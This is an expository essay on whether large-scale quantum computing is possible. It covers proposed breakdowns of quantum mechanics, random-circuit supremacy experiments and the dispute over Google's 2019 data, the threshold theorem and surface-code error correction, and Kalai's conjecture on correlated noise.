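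The obvious candidates for a boundary between possible and impossible states do not work. A ban on tiny amplitudes would rule out the polarised photons. A ban on entanglement among many particles would rule out "cat states", in which every qubit is 0 or every qubit is 1, each with amplitude 1/√2. Experimenters have made superconducting currents that flow both ways round a loop at once, which by some ways of counting puts billions of electrons in such a state. It would be odd to ban only the combination of tiny amplitudes and widespread entanglement, because a simple gate on each qubit separately could then carry a state across a fundamental boundary. A Hadamard gate on every qubit of a cat state turns it into an equal superposition of all strings with an even number of 1s. For a thousand qubits that is 2⁹⁹⁹ strings, all with tiny amplitudes, and the qubits are still entangled.

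Aaronson offered his own candidate, based on how many operations it takes to write a state down. The description starts from single qubits in 0 or 1, and the two allowed operations are putting separate systems side by side and adding states together with chosen amplitudes. Cat states need few operations. Aaronson called a family of states "tree states" if the number of operations needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of qubits. He proved that some states used in error-correcting codes are not tree states. For the states in Shor's algorithm, he could show this only by assuming a conjecture in number theory.

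He wanted an example of a definite hypothesis that experimenters could try to refute, and did not himself think that nature stops at tree states. Even this hypothesis is hard to test, because it concerns how the number of operations grows and doesn't specify a number of qubits at which an experiment would refute it. Goldreich replied that skeptics need not define the boundary, and that it is enough to believe that Shor states take exponentially long to prepare. That position is consistent, but without a boundary or a size, a successful experiment with 100 qubits gives such a skeptic no reason to change his mind about 1,000.

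### Theories that imply a limit

A few physicists have proposed more specific theories. 't Hooft's classical process would operate at about the Planck scale, the extremely small lengths and times at which physicists expect both quantum mechanics and gravity to matter. In his theory, a quantum computer cannot factor large numbers faster than a hypothetical classical computer with parts that small and fast.

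Slagle (2021), *Testing Quantum Mechanics using Noisy Quantum Computers*, estimates this kind of limit in qubits. A processor one centimetre across contains about 2³³⁰ Planck volumes, and a run of a thousandth of a second lasts about 2¹³⁰ Planck times, so the underlying process has about 2⁴⁶⁰ elementary steps available. Simulating a long random sequence of gates on *n* qubits takes roughly 2ⁿ steps by the best general method Slagle knows of, so the process could not keep up beyond about 460 qubits. Each extra qubit doubles the work, so even a large change in the assumptions changes the limit relatively little. A processor 100 light-years across that ran for a century would raise it by only 240 qubits. Allowing six dimensions of space gives about 800 qubits, and also making the underlying lengths and times 10²⁰⁰ times smaller gives about 5,400.

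't Hooft's own limit, factoring numbers with millions of digits, is much higher because ordinary computers can factor numbers far faster than they could by tracking every amplitude. Random gates would expose a theory like his sooner. Nobody has yet built a complete theory of this type, and Slagle says it is unclear how far such a theory could agree with existing experiments.

*Rational Quantum Mechanics* (2025), by the physicist Tim Palmer, replaces the continuous range of quantum states with a discrete set and proposes quantum computers as a test. To see in simplified form how this could limit a computer, suppose every probability had to be a multiple of 1/*N*. A state could then spread evenly over at most *N* outcomes, but *n* qubits have 2ⁿ possible outcomes. The limit would be 332 qubits if *N* were 10¹⁰⁰, and 664 if *N* were 10²⁰⁰. As in Slagle's estimate, even very fine discreteness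 would be detectable in a computer of ordinary size.

Spontaneous-collapse theories, which the interference experiments with sodium clusters tested, pose much less of a threat to quantum computers. In the best-known version, each particle collapses to a definite position about once every 10¹⁵ seconds, along with everything within about 10⁻⁷ metres. Information held in spins would survive. Aaronson calculates that, even if the theory also applied to spins, 10¹⁰ particles within that distance of one another could compute for 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day, before a collapse was likely. Error correction might extend that time.

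Superconducting qubits could be more vulnerable. Vischi, Ferialdi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits of superconducting quantum computers*, studied a related theory in which constant background noise causes collapse. They found that the noise has a negligible direct effect on the qubits. But it would also add to the stray excitations in the superconductor that disturb the qubits, which could spoil practical algorithms on large devices. Such a limit would depend on what the qubits are made of, so it would not apply to quantum computing in general.

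Known alterations to quantum mechanics often make computers more powerful, although most skeptics assume that a replacement theory would make them weaker. Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that many nonlinear versions would let a computer quickly solve NP-complete problems, a large class of search problems that even quantum computers probably can't solve quickly. The derivation above suggests why. A search of 2ⁿ possibilities for a single answer begins with a state that hardly differs from the state for no answer, and linear gates cannot increase that difference. A nonlinear gate that doubled it each time would make it obvious after about *n*/2 steps. Small errors could grow just as fast, so such a machine might be impossible to control. Still, a skeptic who expects quantum mechanics to fail needs a further reason to expect the new theory to favour ordinary computers.

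### Testing what nobody can calculate

Physicists normally calculate what a theory predicts and then compare it with an experiment. Aharonov and Vazirani point out that this procedure fails for highly complex states, because no ordinary computer can calculate the prediction. A second quantum computer could, but trusting its answer would mean assuming that quantum mechanics holds for such states, which is what the experiment is supposed to test. Vazirani therefore asked whether quantum mechanics is falsifiable for such states.

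Some problems, such as factoring, have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can multiply the numbers that a quantum computer returns, so running Shor's algorithm is an experiment as well as an application. But *Interactive Proofs For Quantum Computations* (Aharonov, Ben-Or and Eban, 2008) notes that a 100-qubit machine could factor only numbers that ordinary computers handle easily, and that factoring is a special problem. Factoring correctly does not show that a machine can run every quantum computation.

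Their own answer lets someone with only a few reliable qubits check any computation on a large machine. In the simpler version, the checker adds some extra qubits in state 0 to each qubit of data, scrambles the group with a secret random operation and sends it to the machine for storage. To apply a gate, the checker recalls the groups involved, unscrambles them, applies the gate, scrambles them again and returns them. If the machine has tampered with a group, some of its extra qubits will very probably no longer be 0 after unscrambling. In a second version, the machine carries out the gates itself. Both versions assume that quantum mechanics is accurate for the checker's few qubits, which is roughly what premise 1 provides. A checker with no qubits can use other tests, but the best-established ones need about as large a machine as factoring does, according to *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*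 (Hangleiter, 2026).

Slagle's proposal requires much less. The experimenter starts with every qubit in 0, applies layers of random gates, applies the inverse gates in reverse order, and checks whether every qubit is 0 again. The correct answer is known in advance, however complex the state was halfway through. If quantum mechanics is right, ordinary errors make the success rate fall by a constant factor with each added layer. If a weaker classical process underlies quantum mechanics, the rate should start to fall much faster beyond a certain depth. With one gate error in 1,000 and 100 million runs, Slagle estimates that the test could reach about 80 qubits and 90 layers on a flat chip. Reaching 2,000 qubits, enough to challenge most of the theories he has in mind, would require an error rate of about 8 in a million.

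A computer could cheat on the test by detecting that the second half undoes the first and just returning zeros. Slagle assumes that no such shortcut occurs in nature. The test would also fail to detect a departure from quantum mechanics that the inverse gates happened to undo.

### Random-circuit experiments

Several groups have tested complex states more directly by running random gates and measuring the result. Google reported the first large experiment in *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor* (2019). It ran 20 cycles of gates on 53 qubits, whose joint state had 2⁵³ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁶.

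Random gates make some outcomes more likely than others, in a pattern that differs for each circuit. To score the machine, researchers calculate the ideal probability of each string of 0s and 1s it produced, average these probabilities, multiply by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of qubits, and subtract 1. A perfect machine scores 1 on average, and one that returns uniformly random strings scores 0. If the noise is weak enough, the score is close to the fidelity of the whole state, which is roughly the probability that a run of the circuit contains no error.

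That probability can be predicted from the parts alone. If errors are independent, the chance of an error-free run is the product of the chances that each operation succeeds. *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020) gives the number of gates in Google's largest circuits as 1,113 on single qubits and 430 on pairs. The average error rates, which Kalai, Shoham and Voelkmann (2025) list in *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments*, were 0.16% for one-qubit gates, 0.62% for two-qubit gates and 3.8% for reading out a qubit. The prediction is then:

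(1 − 0.0016)¹¹¹³ × (1 − 0.0062)⁴³⁰ × (1 − 0.038)⁵³ ≈ 0.168 × 0.069 × 0.128 ≈ 0.0015

The predicted fidelity is 0.15%. *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) reports a measured value of 0.224% ± 0.021%. The prediction assumes an average of about 6.5 errors per run, so lowering all the error rates by only 6% would close the gap. Google also suggested using a cruder average that combines the one-qubit and two-qubit errors, which gives 0.23%. The team reported that predictions using a separate error rate for each component agreed with measurements to within 10–20%.

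A score of 0.2% means that nearly every run went wrong, and the team needed 30 million strings to measure it. Yet the score was more than ten times its uncertainty. If quantum mechanics had failed badly for these states, there would have been no reason for the outcomes it predicts as likely to appear more often than the others.

The supplement also describes a comparison that bears more directly on premise 2. The team ran circuits with and without the gates that entangle two halves of the chip with each other. For up to 38 qubits, the measured fidelities typically agreed to within about 5%, although the complete circuits produced far more entanglement. So the extra entanglement caused no noticeable further loss of fidelity.

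These tests are much looser than those of the electron's magnetic moment. An unknown effect that caused one extra error in every 10,000 operations would reduce the fidelity of the largest circuits, which had 1,596 gates and readouts, by about 15%. This is within the reported disagreement, so the experiment rules out a large failure of the theory at 10¹⁶ amplitudes but does not rule out a small one.

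Other groups have since run the same kind of experiment on larger and better machines. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) describes the first of several of these experiments at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). The figures below come mostly from Hangleiter.

| Published | Group and type of qubit | Qubits | Layers of gates | Two-qubit error rate |
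|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google, superconducting | 53 | 20 | about 0.6% |
| 2021 | USTC, superconducting | 56 | 20 | similar to Google's |
| 2024 | Google, superconducting | 70 | up to 32 | about 0.4% |
| 2025 | USTC, superconducting | 83 | up to 32 | about 0.4% |
| 2025 | Quantinuum, trapped ions | 56 | 20 | about 0.15% |
| 2026 | Quantinuum, trapped ions | 98 | 26 | below 0.15% |

The superconducting machines reached fidelities of around 0.1%, and the ion machines about 10%. Hangleiter concludes that quantum mechanics, together with models of the noise, predicted all the observed results, and that nobody has seen a deviation caused by new physics.

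For the largest circuits, this conclusion is indirect. Nobody can calculate the ideal probabilities, so the groups extrapolate from smaller or simplified circuits, or run a circuit forwards and backwards, much as Slagle proposed. The score can also mislead, because it stays well above the true fidelity when the noise is too strong. Some fast classical programs exploit this gap to score well without imitating the quantum state. Hangleiter finds that the noise in the 2019 experiment was right at the limit for the score to be reliable, and that the later experiments were within that limit. He compares the situation to Bell tests in the 1980s, when most physicists accepted the result although loopholes remained.

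Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match its 200-second run. Other researchers matched it within two years of that estimate, and computers can now match the samples in minutes. These simulations refuted the claim that the machine had done something no ordinary computer could do. But they also supported premise 2, because they let researchers calculate the score of the full 53-qubit circuits, which agreed with Google's estimate of that score within the error bars.

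The experiments are still well below the proposed limits. The largest used 98 qubits, while Slagle estimates that if a classical process underlies quantum mechanics, seeing the theory fail would take at least about 460 qubits and deeper circuits. These experiments are evidence against a breakdown at a few dozen qubits, but not against 't Hooft's theory.

### The dispute over the 2019 data

Kalai and several colleagues have spent years examining Google's data and think the predictions were suspiciously good. Google argued that errors in its estimates of hundreds of separate rates mostly cancel. If each estimate is off by about 20% in a random direction, the combined prediction for a typical 53-qubit circuit with 14 cycles should be off by only about 8.6%. But this holds only if the errors are independent and unbiased. If every rate were 20% too low, the same prediction would be too high by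 a factor of almost three. Kalai and his colleagues consider it implausible that hundreds of estimates had no shared bias, and suspect that the team adjusted its calibration in a way that moved the results towards the expected values.

Google never supplied the individual error rates for the two-qubit gates, so the critics read them off a coloured figure in the paper, but could not reproduce Google's predictions with them. They also found that two files of readout errors, which Google released a year apart, differ by far more than 20%. For one qubit, the chance of reading a 0 as a 1 is 12.96% in the first file and 0.44% in the second. Google had said that its published predictions allowed for small drifts in the rates, but this difference is hard to call small. Kalai, Rinott and Shoham (2023), in *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim*, add that the distribution of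 the output strings does not fit Google's noise model, or any other specific model.

Some of the critics' own work supports Google. They devised another way to estimate the fidelity, and its results agreed well with Google's values for up to 30 qubits, according to *Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2022). They acknowledge in the 2023 paper that Google's claim appeared to refute Kalai's theory, which may have biased his assessment.

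Repetition by other groups is a better reply to the critics than any argument about the 2019 files, though the critics object to the later experiments too. Quantinuum says it used no special calibration. Kalai and colleagues object that it took only 20 to 100 strings from each of many circuits, too few to examine the distribution. They also found that multiplying success rates overestimated the measured scores in USTC's 83-qubit experiment by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7. When the USTC team included errors in idle qubits and in preparing the initial state, the prediction fell to 0.5 to 0.7 times the measured score. The machine thus did better than the more complete model predicted, whereas a failure of quantum mechanics should have made it do worse.

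If the critics are right, the 2019 data cannot support a claim of 10–20% agreement, and the limit on unknown errors based on that claim is too optimistic. Their findings are not evidence that quantum mechanics failed. The disputed rule matters even more for Kalai's argument about noise, because the rule assumes that errors are independent.

### What a failure would mean

Supporters often say that trying to build a quantum computer is worthwhile because it will produce either the machine or a revolution in physics. Aaronson wrote in 2006 that a fundamental obstacle would "overturn our most basic ideas about the physical world". Shor has said that he would expect a Nobel Prize to be awarded if a failing quantum computer gave conclusive evidence of nonlinearity in quantum mechanics.

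Levin imagines a less exciting result in which small quantum computers work, but progress stops long before they can compete with pencil and paper at factoring. The prize committee wants more specific evidence against quantum mechanics than a machine that doesn't work, but identifying the machine's state would take a measuring device larger than the universe. Aaronson answers that showing the state was far from the predicted one would be enough. James Cronin and Val Fitch won the 1980 Nobel Prize in physics for showing that a symmetry of nature fails, without supplying a replacement theory.

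Aaronson is right that if premise 2 failed, quantum mechanics would be wrong in a regime where physicists now rely on it, and finding the boundary would be one of the great discoveries in science. He also argues that if no quantum computer can ever outperform ordinary ones, then ordinary computers must be able to simulate efficiently every quantum system found in nature, including superconductors and the hot matter of the early universe, which would itself be astonishing. But he concedes that it is also consistent for nature to perform enormous quantum computations that nobody can ever use.

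An obstacle could also be fundamental without contradicting quantum mechanics. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the mathematician Greg Kuperberg called a new law of thermodynamics the most serious possibility, though he did not expect one. Such a law would make premise 4 false but leave the Schrödinger equation, and so premise 2, intact. It would still be a major discovery about large systems. If a quantum computer proved too difficult or expensive to build, physics would not change.

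To an outsider, these failures could all look like the same stalled project. A breakdown of quantum mechanics should cause extra errors that increase with the complexity of the state, even though the same gates work as well as ever when tested in pairs. Correlated noise could produce a similar pattern, so physicists who saw this pattern would still have to work out whether the theory was wrong or the noise was responsible.

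## What the threshold theorem proves and what it assumes

The linearity of quantum mechanics stops each small error from growing, but errors can still add up and ruin a computation. Premise 3 says that if the noise is weak and local enough, a machine can remove errors faster than they build up, however long it runs. This is the only one of the five premises that mathematicians can prove. They proved it in the mid-1990s, while several well-known physicists were arguing that noise made long quantum computations hopeless.

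### The noise objection

Suppose that each gate fails independently with a probability of one in a thousand. A run of a million gates then has 1,000 errors on average, and the chance that it has none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10⁴³⁴. For a 50% chance of an error-free run, the error rate would have to be about 7 in 10 million. Longer runs need proportionally lower error rates, and Kalai notes that most physicists and computer scientists think it unrealistic to expect hardware to achieve them.

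Unruh's *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers* calculates that when each qubit in a quantum memory interacts weakly with warm surroundings, the chance that the memory keeps its superposition falls exponentially with the number of qubits. Repeating the computation until a run succeeds doesn't help, because the number of repetitions needed also grows exponentially and cancels the quantum computer's advantage. Landauer warned in *Is Quantum Mechanics Useful?* (1995) that small errors would accumulate and send the computation off track. He also suggested that every paper on quantum computing carry a disclaimer that ends by saying the paper's proposal "probably will not work". Physics Today's *Quantum information is exciting and important* (2021) reprints the disclaimer.

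In *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?* (1996), Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond compared how long a qubit keeps its state with how long a gate takes, and argued that this ratio must be about as large as the number of qubits times the number of gates. Factoring a four-bit number, which is at most 15, would take about 20 qubits and 20,000 gates, so the ratio would have to be 400,000. The required ratio grows at least as the cube of the number's length, so a 400-bit number would need a ratio of about 4 × 10¹¹. Ion gates then took a tenth of a millisecond, so each qubit would have had to keep its state for more than a year.

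They doubted that engineers could close this gap. A stronger laser makes an ion gate faster but also makes the ion more likely to jump to an unstable level and lose its state. They estimated that the ratio for gates of this type could not exceed about 3 million, enough for a four-bit number and not much more.

### Correcting errors without reading the data

Error correction starts by spreading one qubit over several. The simplest code turns *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ into *a*|000⟩ + *b*|111⟩, where the brackets mark basic states. This is different from making three copies, which would have eight amplitudes, including *a*²*b* for the outcome 001, whereas the encoded state has only two.

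The machine then checks whether neighbouring qubits agree. It takes a spare qubit in state 0, flips it if the first qubit is 1, flips it again if the second is 1, and measures it. A result of 0 means the two qubits agree. In the encoded state, they agree in both parts of the superposition, so the measurement always gives 0 and reveals nothing about *a* or *b*.

If the middle qubit flips by accident, the state becomes *a*|010⟩ + *b*|101⟩. The first and second qubits now disagree in both parts, and so do the second and third. If no more than one qubit has flipped, only a flip of the middle qubit produces this pair of results, so the machine flips it back. Gottesman's *Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerance* calls these results the error syndrome.

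Qubits are also subject to an error that ordinary bits don't have. A *phase flip* changes the sign of the second amplitude, so *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ becomes *a*|0⟩ − *b*|1⟩. The three-qubit code makes this problem worse, because a phase flip on any of its qubits gives *a*|000⟩ − *b*|111⟩, which passes both checks. With an error rate of one in a thousand for each kind of flip, the code lowers the rate of uncorrected bit flips to about 3 in a million but raises the rate of phase flips to about 3 in a thousand.

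A Hadamard gate turns a phase flip into a bit flip, so adding Hadamard gates to the bit-flip code makes it protect against phase flips instead. Shor combined the two codes into a nine-qubit code that corrects any error on any single qubit (Harrow 2012, *Flying Machines of the 21st Century?*). Andrew Steane found a code that does the same with seven qubits.

Landauer worried about small errors as well as flips. A laser pulse that is a little too long, for example, turns a qubit slightly too far without flipping it. An ordinary chip stays reliable because it keeps restoring slightly wrong voltages to their standard values. Amplitudes can take any value, so it was hard to see what values a quantum computer could restore them to.

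The parity checks solve this problem too, because quantum mechanics is linear. Any change to a single qubit is a combination of four possibilities: no change, a bit flip, a phase flip, or both flips together. Suppose the overlong pulse leaves the encoded state mostly correct, plus a small part with amplitude 0.03 in which one qubit has flipped. The checks give different results for the two parts, so measuring the spare qubits leaves only one of them. With 99.91% probability, the small part disappears and the state is exactly right again. Otherwise, the qubit has flipped completely, and the machine finds the flip and reverses it. Treating every error as a flip is therefore a "self-fulfilling prophecy", as Gottesman puts it in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*.

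Landauer also asked how a code could catch a slightly wrong gate when nothing in the code specifies which gate the programmer intended. The faulty gate might turn one valid encoded state into another, which would pass every check. Preskill's *Quantum Computing: Pro and Con* (1997) answers that this would take at least three flips in the same block of qubits if the code corrects one error. If each flip has a small probability ε, the probability of such an undetected error is of order ε³. A more common failure, with a probability of order ε², is that two flips look like a different single flip. The gates that a machine can safely apply to encoded qubits also form a discrete set. A slightly wrong gate is therefore much more likely to cause a detectable error than to act as another valid gate.

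### Nested codes

Haroche and Raimond knew about the first error-correcting codes, but objected, correctly, that preparing and measuring entangled states would introduce further errors. Even a perfect two-qubit gate can spread an existing error from one qubit to the other.

Fault-tolerant circuits limit this spread. To apply a gate to two encoded qubits, the machine typically lets the first physical qubit of one block interact only with the first of the other, the second only with the second, and so on. One faulty gate then causes at most one error in each block, which the code can correct. Some necessary gates don't work this way, so the machine carries them out using extra states that it prepares and tests first.

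A block now fails only if at least two operations fail before the next correction. Let *p* be the probability that one physical operation fails, and let *C* be the number of pairs of operations that can ruin the block by failing together. The error rate of an encoded gate is then about *Cp*². Many of these pairs include operations in the correction circuits, so the estimate includes the errors that correction introduces. Encoding helps if *Cp*² < *p*, or equivalently if *p* < 1/*C*. The threshold *p*ₜ is therefore 1/*C*, and the encoded error rate is about *p*²/*p*ₜ.

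One code reduces the error rate only by a fixed amount, so a long enough computation would still fail. Nesting the codes solves this. Each of the seven qubits in a block can itself be an encoded block of seven, and the formula applies again with the new error rate in place of *p*. After *k* levels, the error rate is *p*ₜ(*p*/*p*ₜ)^(2ᵏ).

The table uses a threshold of 1% for illustration and counts only the qubits that hold data.

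| Levels of encoding | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Error rate per gate, starting at 0.1% | Chance of a million gates without an error | Error rate per gate, starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 2% |
| 1 | 7 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 4% |
| 2 | 49 | 1 in a million | 37% | 16% |
| 3 | 343 | 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | Certain failure |

Below the threshold, each level squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold but multiplies the number of qubits by only seven. If the number of gates in the computation is squared, roughly one more level is enough. Above the threshold, each level increases the error rate.

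In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, Aharonov and Ben-Or gave one of the first proofs that a fixed error rate is good enough for a computation of any length. Shor's earlier method had required the error rate to fall, though only slowly, as computations grew. Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek proved a similar theorem independently, as did Alexei Kitaev. A full proof is harder than the argument above, partly because it requires defining an error rate for a block that is itself part of a larger block.

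These results entered the debate within months. In letters printed in Physics Today's *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable*, Christopher Monroe and David Wineland wrote that, according to Shor, a ratio between 10⁴ and 10⁸ might be enough for any number of operations. Haroche and Raimond replied that codes would add their own errors and make already very difficult experiments far harder.

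They were right about the burden of error correction. Gottesman warns that nested codes often need 1,000 or more physical qubits for each logical one. But their main argument no longer holds, because under the theorem the required ratio does not grow with the computation. Their proposed ceiling of 3 million corresponds to an error rate of about 3 in 10 million, which is far below the thresholds of later codes, so even if they were right about the ceiling, it would not prevent a large quantum computer.

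### The surface code

Aharonov and Ben-Or estimated their threshold at about one error in a million operations. The surface code, now one of the most widely studied codes, tolerates far more noise. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports a threshold of about 0.7–0.8% from some simulations and a range of 0.7–1.1% from others. These figures apply to particular noise models and programs for interpreting the checks, so they are not proven limits for every device.

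The surface code arranges its qubits in a flat grid, and each check involves at most four neighbours. Engineers make the grid larger instead of nesting codes. They describe its size by the *code distance*, *d*, which is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the encoded information without any check detecting them. A grid of distance *d* has *d*² data qubits and *d*² − 1 check qubits, or 2*d*² − 1 in total.

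A distance-7 code can correct any three errors, so it fails only if at least four occur in an unlucky arrangement. In general, a failure takes at least (*d* + 1)/2 errors, and the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (*p*/*p*ₜ) raised to that power. Increasing the distance by two raises this minimum by one, which divides the logical error rate by a factor called Λ (lambda), about *p*ₜ/*p*.

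*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports that Google achieved a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle of correction at distance 7, with Λ = 2.14, meaning that the error rate is divided by 2.14 each time the distance increases by two. To reach one in a million, the rate would have to fall by a factor of 1,430. If Λ stayed the same, nine increases in distance would divide the rate by about 940, which is not enough, and ten would divide it by about 2,010, giving an error rate of 7 in 10 million. Ten increases would bring the distance to 27, which takes 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits for one logical qubit.

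Many applications need error rates below one in 10 billion. For that rate, the same formula gives a distance of 51 and 5,201 physical qubits, so making the logical qubit 10,000 times more reliable takes less than four times as many physical qubits. Better hardware would help much more, because at distance 27 the logical error rate is proportional to the 14th power of the physical error rate. Halving the physical rate would divide the logical rate by about 16,000.

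All of these calculations assume that Λ stays constant as the grid grows. This requires that the added qubits be as good as the existing ones and that larger grids not suffer from new kinds of error. If Λ averaged 1.8 over the remaining steps instead of 2.14, reaching one in a million would take a distance of 33 and 2,177 qubits. If some event scrambled the whole grid once every 100,000 cycles, no distance would be enough. The formula cannot show whether such events happen, because it assumes that errors are nearly independent.

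### The conditions

The table below lists the theorem's main conditions, together with ways in which theorists have relaxed them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How far it can be relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below the threshold | Above it, correction adds errors faster than it removes them | Better codes have raised the threshold, but it cannot be removed |
| Locality | A faulty gate must damage only the qubits it acts on | Weak effects on other qubits are tolerable. Gates can also be limited to neighbouring qubits, usually with a lower threshold |
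| Weak correlation | Several errors in one block must be much rarer than one | Errors can be related in space and time if the relation weakens fast enough |
| Parallel operation | Idle qubits go wrong while they wait for correction | The machine can do fewer things at once, at the cost of a lower threshold |
| Fresh qubits | Each round of checks needs qubits in a known state | The fresh qubits can be slightly faulty |
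| Fast decoding | An ordinary computer must interpret the checks as quickly as they arrive | Aharonov and Ben-Or's 1996 proof avoids measurements during the computation, but practical designs use them |

The need for fresh qubits comes from thermodynamics. Errors add disorder to the machine, and the checks move this disorder into spare qubits, which the machine then resets or discards. Gottesman compares the process to a refrigerator. Decoding must keep pace with the checks because some later gates depend on their results. If the decoder falls behind, the backlog of unprocessed results can make the computation exponentially slower.

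Dyakonov gives a longer list of assumptions in *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing* (2012). It includes the absence of systematic errors and of *leakage*, in which a qubit ends up in a third state besides 0 and 1. He argues that the theorem assumes these conditions hold exactly and that almost nobody has examined whether real machines can come close to meeting them.

Preskill had discussed both problems in 1997. A simple circuit can detect a leaked qubit so that the machine can replace it, and the replacement is easy to correct because its position is known. Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose each of 1,000 gates causes an unwanted flip with amplitude 0.001, or a probability of one in a million. If the errors have random signs, their probabilities add up to about one in a thousand. If they all have the same sign, their amplitudes add up to about 1, so a flip is likely.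 In the worst case, a threshold of 10⁻⁵ for random errors becomes about 10⁻¹⁰ for systematic ones. Preskill expected this to matter less in practice, because systematic errors often cancel over a long computation and engineers can trace their causes.

Aaronson, in *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, says that a slow drift in what a device treats as 0 and 1 is another source of noise, which the theorem covers if the drift is small enough. So Dyakonov is wrong that the assumptions have to hold exactly. He has a better case when he asks how closely real machines satisfy them. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Preskill was somewhat sympathetic to the view that theorists should do more to connect the assumptions to realistic noise. Gottesman had written that he knew of no proposed machine that met all the common assumptions, although he added that none of the assumptions he listed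 was completely necessary.

### Correlated noise

The condition most open to dispute is that errors are only weakly correlated. Preskill explained in 1997 that if the error rate is one in a million, the theorem also requires the chance of two errors in the same block to be about one in a trillion. He called this "a very strong assumption".

*How Quantum Computers Can Fail* (Kalai, 2008) gives an example that shows why a low average error rate isn't enough for error correction to work. Suppose that each bit in a large block has an error one time in 1,000, but that any given pair has errors together one time in 50,000, instead of the one time in a million that independence would imply. This could happen if 95% of cycles had no errors and the other 5% had an error rate of 2%. The average is still 0.1%, below a threshold of 1%. But in one cycle out of 20, the error rate is twice the threshold,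 and a larger code would make failure in those cycles more likely.

The first proofs mostly assumed independent errors, and later ones allow some correlation. In Harrow's simple version of the requirement, the chance of *k* simultaneous errors must fall at least as fast as *q*ᵏ for some small number *q*, which can be larger than the error rate for a single qubit. In Kalai's example, the chance of *k* errors on *k* given qubits is 0.05 × 0.02ᵏ. For large *k*, *q* would have to be close to 2%, so the condition fails if the threshold is 1%.

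Preskill (2012), in *Sufficient condition on noise correlations for scalable quantum computing*, proved a more general result. He modeled noise as unwanted interactions between the qubits and their surroundings, and allowed each interaction to affect any number of qubits at once. For each group size *k*, he added up the strengths of all such interactions involving a given qubit and multiplied the sum by the duration of a gate. Fault-tolerant computation is possible if the result is at most α*ᵏ* for every *k*, where α is a constant below about 10⁻⁵. The bound is therefore at most about 10⁻¹⁰ for pairs and 10⁻¹⁵ for groups of three.

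The total must also stay finite as the machine grows, which means the interactions have to weaken with distance. On a flat chip, the number of qubits at a given distance grows in proportion to that distance, so the interaction between two qubits has to fall faster than the inverse square of the distance between them.

This condition covers many kinds of correlated noise and needs no assumption about the initial state of the surroundings. But it is very strict, because the strengths in the proof behave like amplitudes, so a strength of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to an error probability of only about 10⁻⁸. The condition is a sufficient one, so a machine that violates it might still work. The proof also leaves out some common kinds of surroundings, such as electromagnetic fields, whose effect on a qubit has no fixed upper limit in the mathematics. Separate proofs cover some of these cases, but they require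 further assumptions about how strong the noise is at different frequencies, and some skeptics dispute those assumptions.

Any proof of the threshold theorem must assume some limit on the errors. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek point out in *Threshold Accuracy for Quantum Computation* that no general theorem would be possible if the errors in each operation could be completely arbitrary. A single such error could erase every qubit in the machine.

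### What the success of quantum mechanics supports

Experimental tests of quantum mechanics support the theorem's description of a quantum computer. The parity checks depend on linearity and entanglement, and Preskill's proof uses the Schrödinger equation for the noise as well as the gates. If premise 2 is true, these parts of the argument apply to large machines.

The noise conditions are different, because they concern which interactions exist in a particular machine and how strong they are. Physicists have to put this information into the Schrödinger equation before they can calculate how the machine will behave. A machine with strongly correlated noise would obey quantum mechanics just as a quiet one would, and the electron's magnetic moment would be the same in either case.

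In a comment on Harrow's post, the researcher Joe Fitzsimons argued that physicists know in great detail how particles interact at low energies, and that these particles interact in pairs, which greatly limits correlated noise. But a qubit can be made of many particles. As Preskill notes, the interactions in his theorem are those left between whole qubits after averaging over faster and smaller processes, and these can involve many qubits at once.

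Preskill concludes that large-scale quantum computing can fail in principle only if quantum mechanics breaks down for highly entangled systems or if noise is correlated strongly enough to defeat error correction. The success of quantum mechanics is evidence against a breakdown but provides much less evidence about the noise. Aharonov, who helped prove the theorem, considered the theoretical question closed in a sense but still asked, "Are the assumptions on the noise correct?" Answering that question requires measurements on real devices.

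## Whether noise in real devices behaves as the theorem requires

Real quantum processors have correlated noise. Neighbouring qubits disturb one another, and a cosmic ray can cause errors in many qubits at once. Premise 4 is true if engineers can make such events rare and local enough for error correction to work. Kalai thinks engineers cannot do this, although he accepts both quantum mechanics and the threshold theorem.

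### Kalai's conjecture

Everyone agrees that a gate acting on two qubits sometimes replaces their joint state with a completely random one, which erases whatever information the pair held. In the version of his conjecture published in September 2026, Kalai conjectures that every entangled pair of physical qubits undergoes this error at a rate comparable to that of a two-qubit gate, even if no gate ever acted on those two qubits together.

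Suppose three qubits sit in a row and each two-qubit gate erases its pair with a probability of 0.005. One gate entangles qubits 1 and 2, and a second entangles qubits 2 and 3. A suitable measurement of qubit 2 then leaves qubits 1 and 3 in a Bell state, although they never interacted. If the gates fail independently, they directly erase both end qubits only when both gates fail, which has a probability of 0.005², or 0.000025. Kalai predicts that the rate of joint erasure stays near 0.005, about 200 times higher.

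One failed gate is enough to spoil a Bell state, so even on the standard assumptions, the final pair of qubits is bad about 1% of the time. The disagreement is about how often the noise acts on both qubits together.

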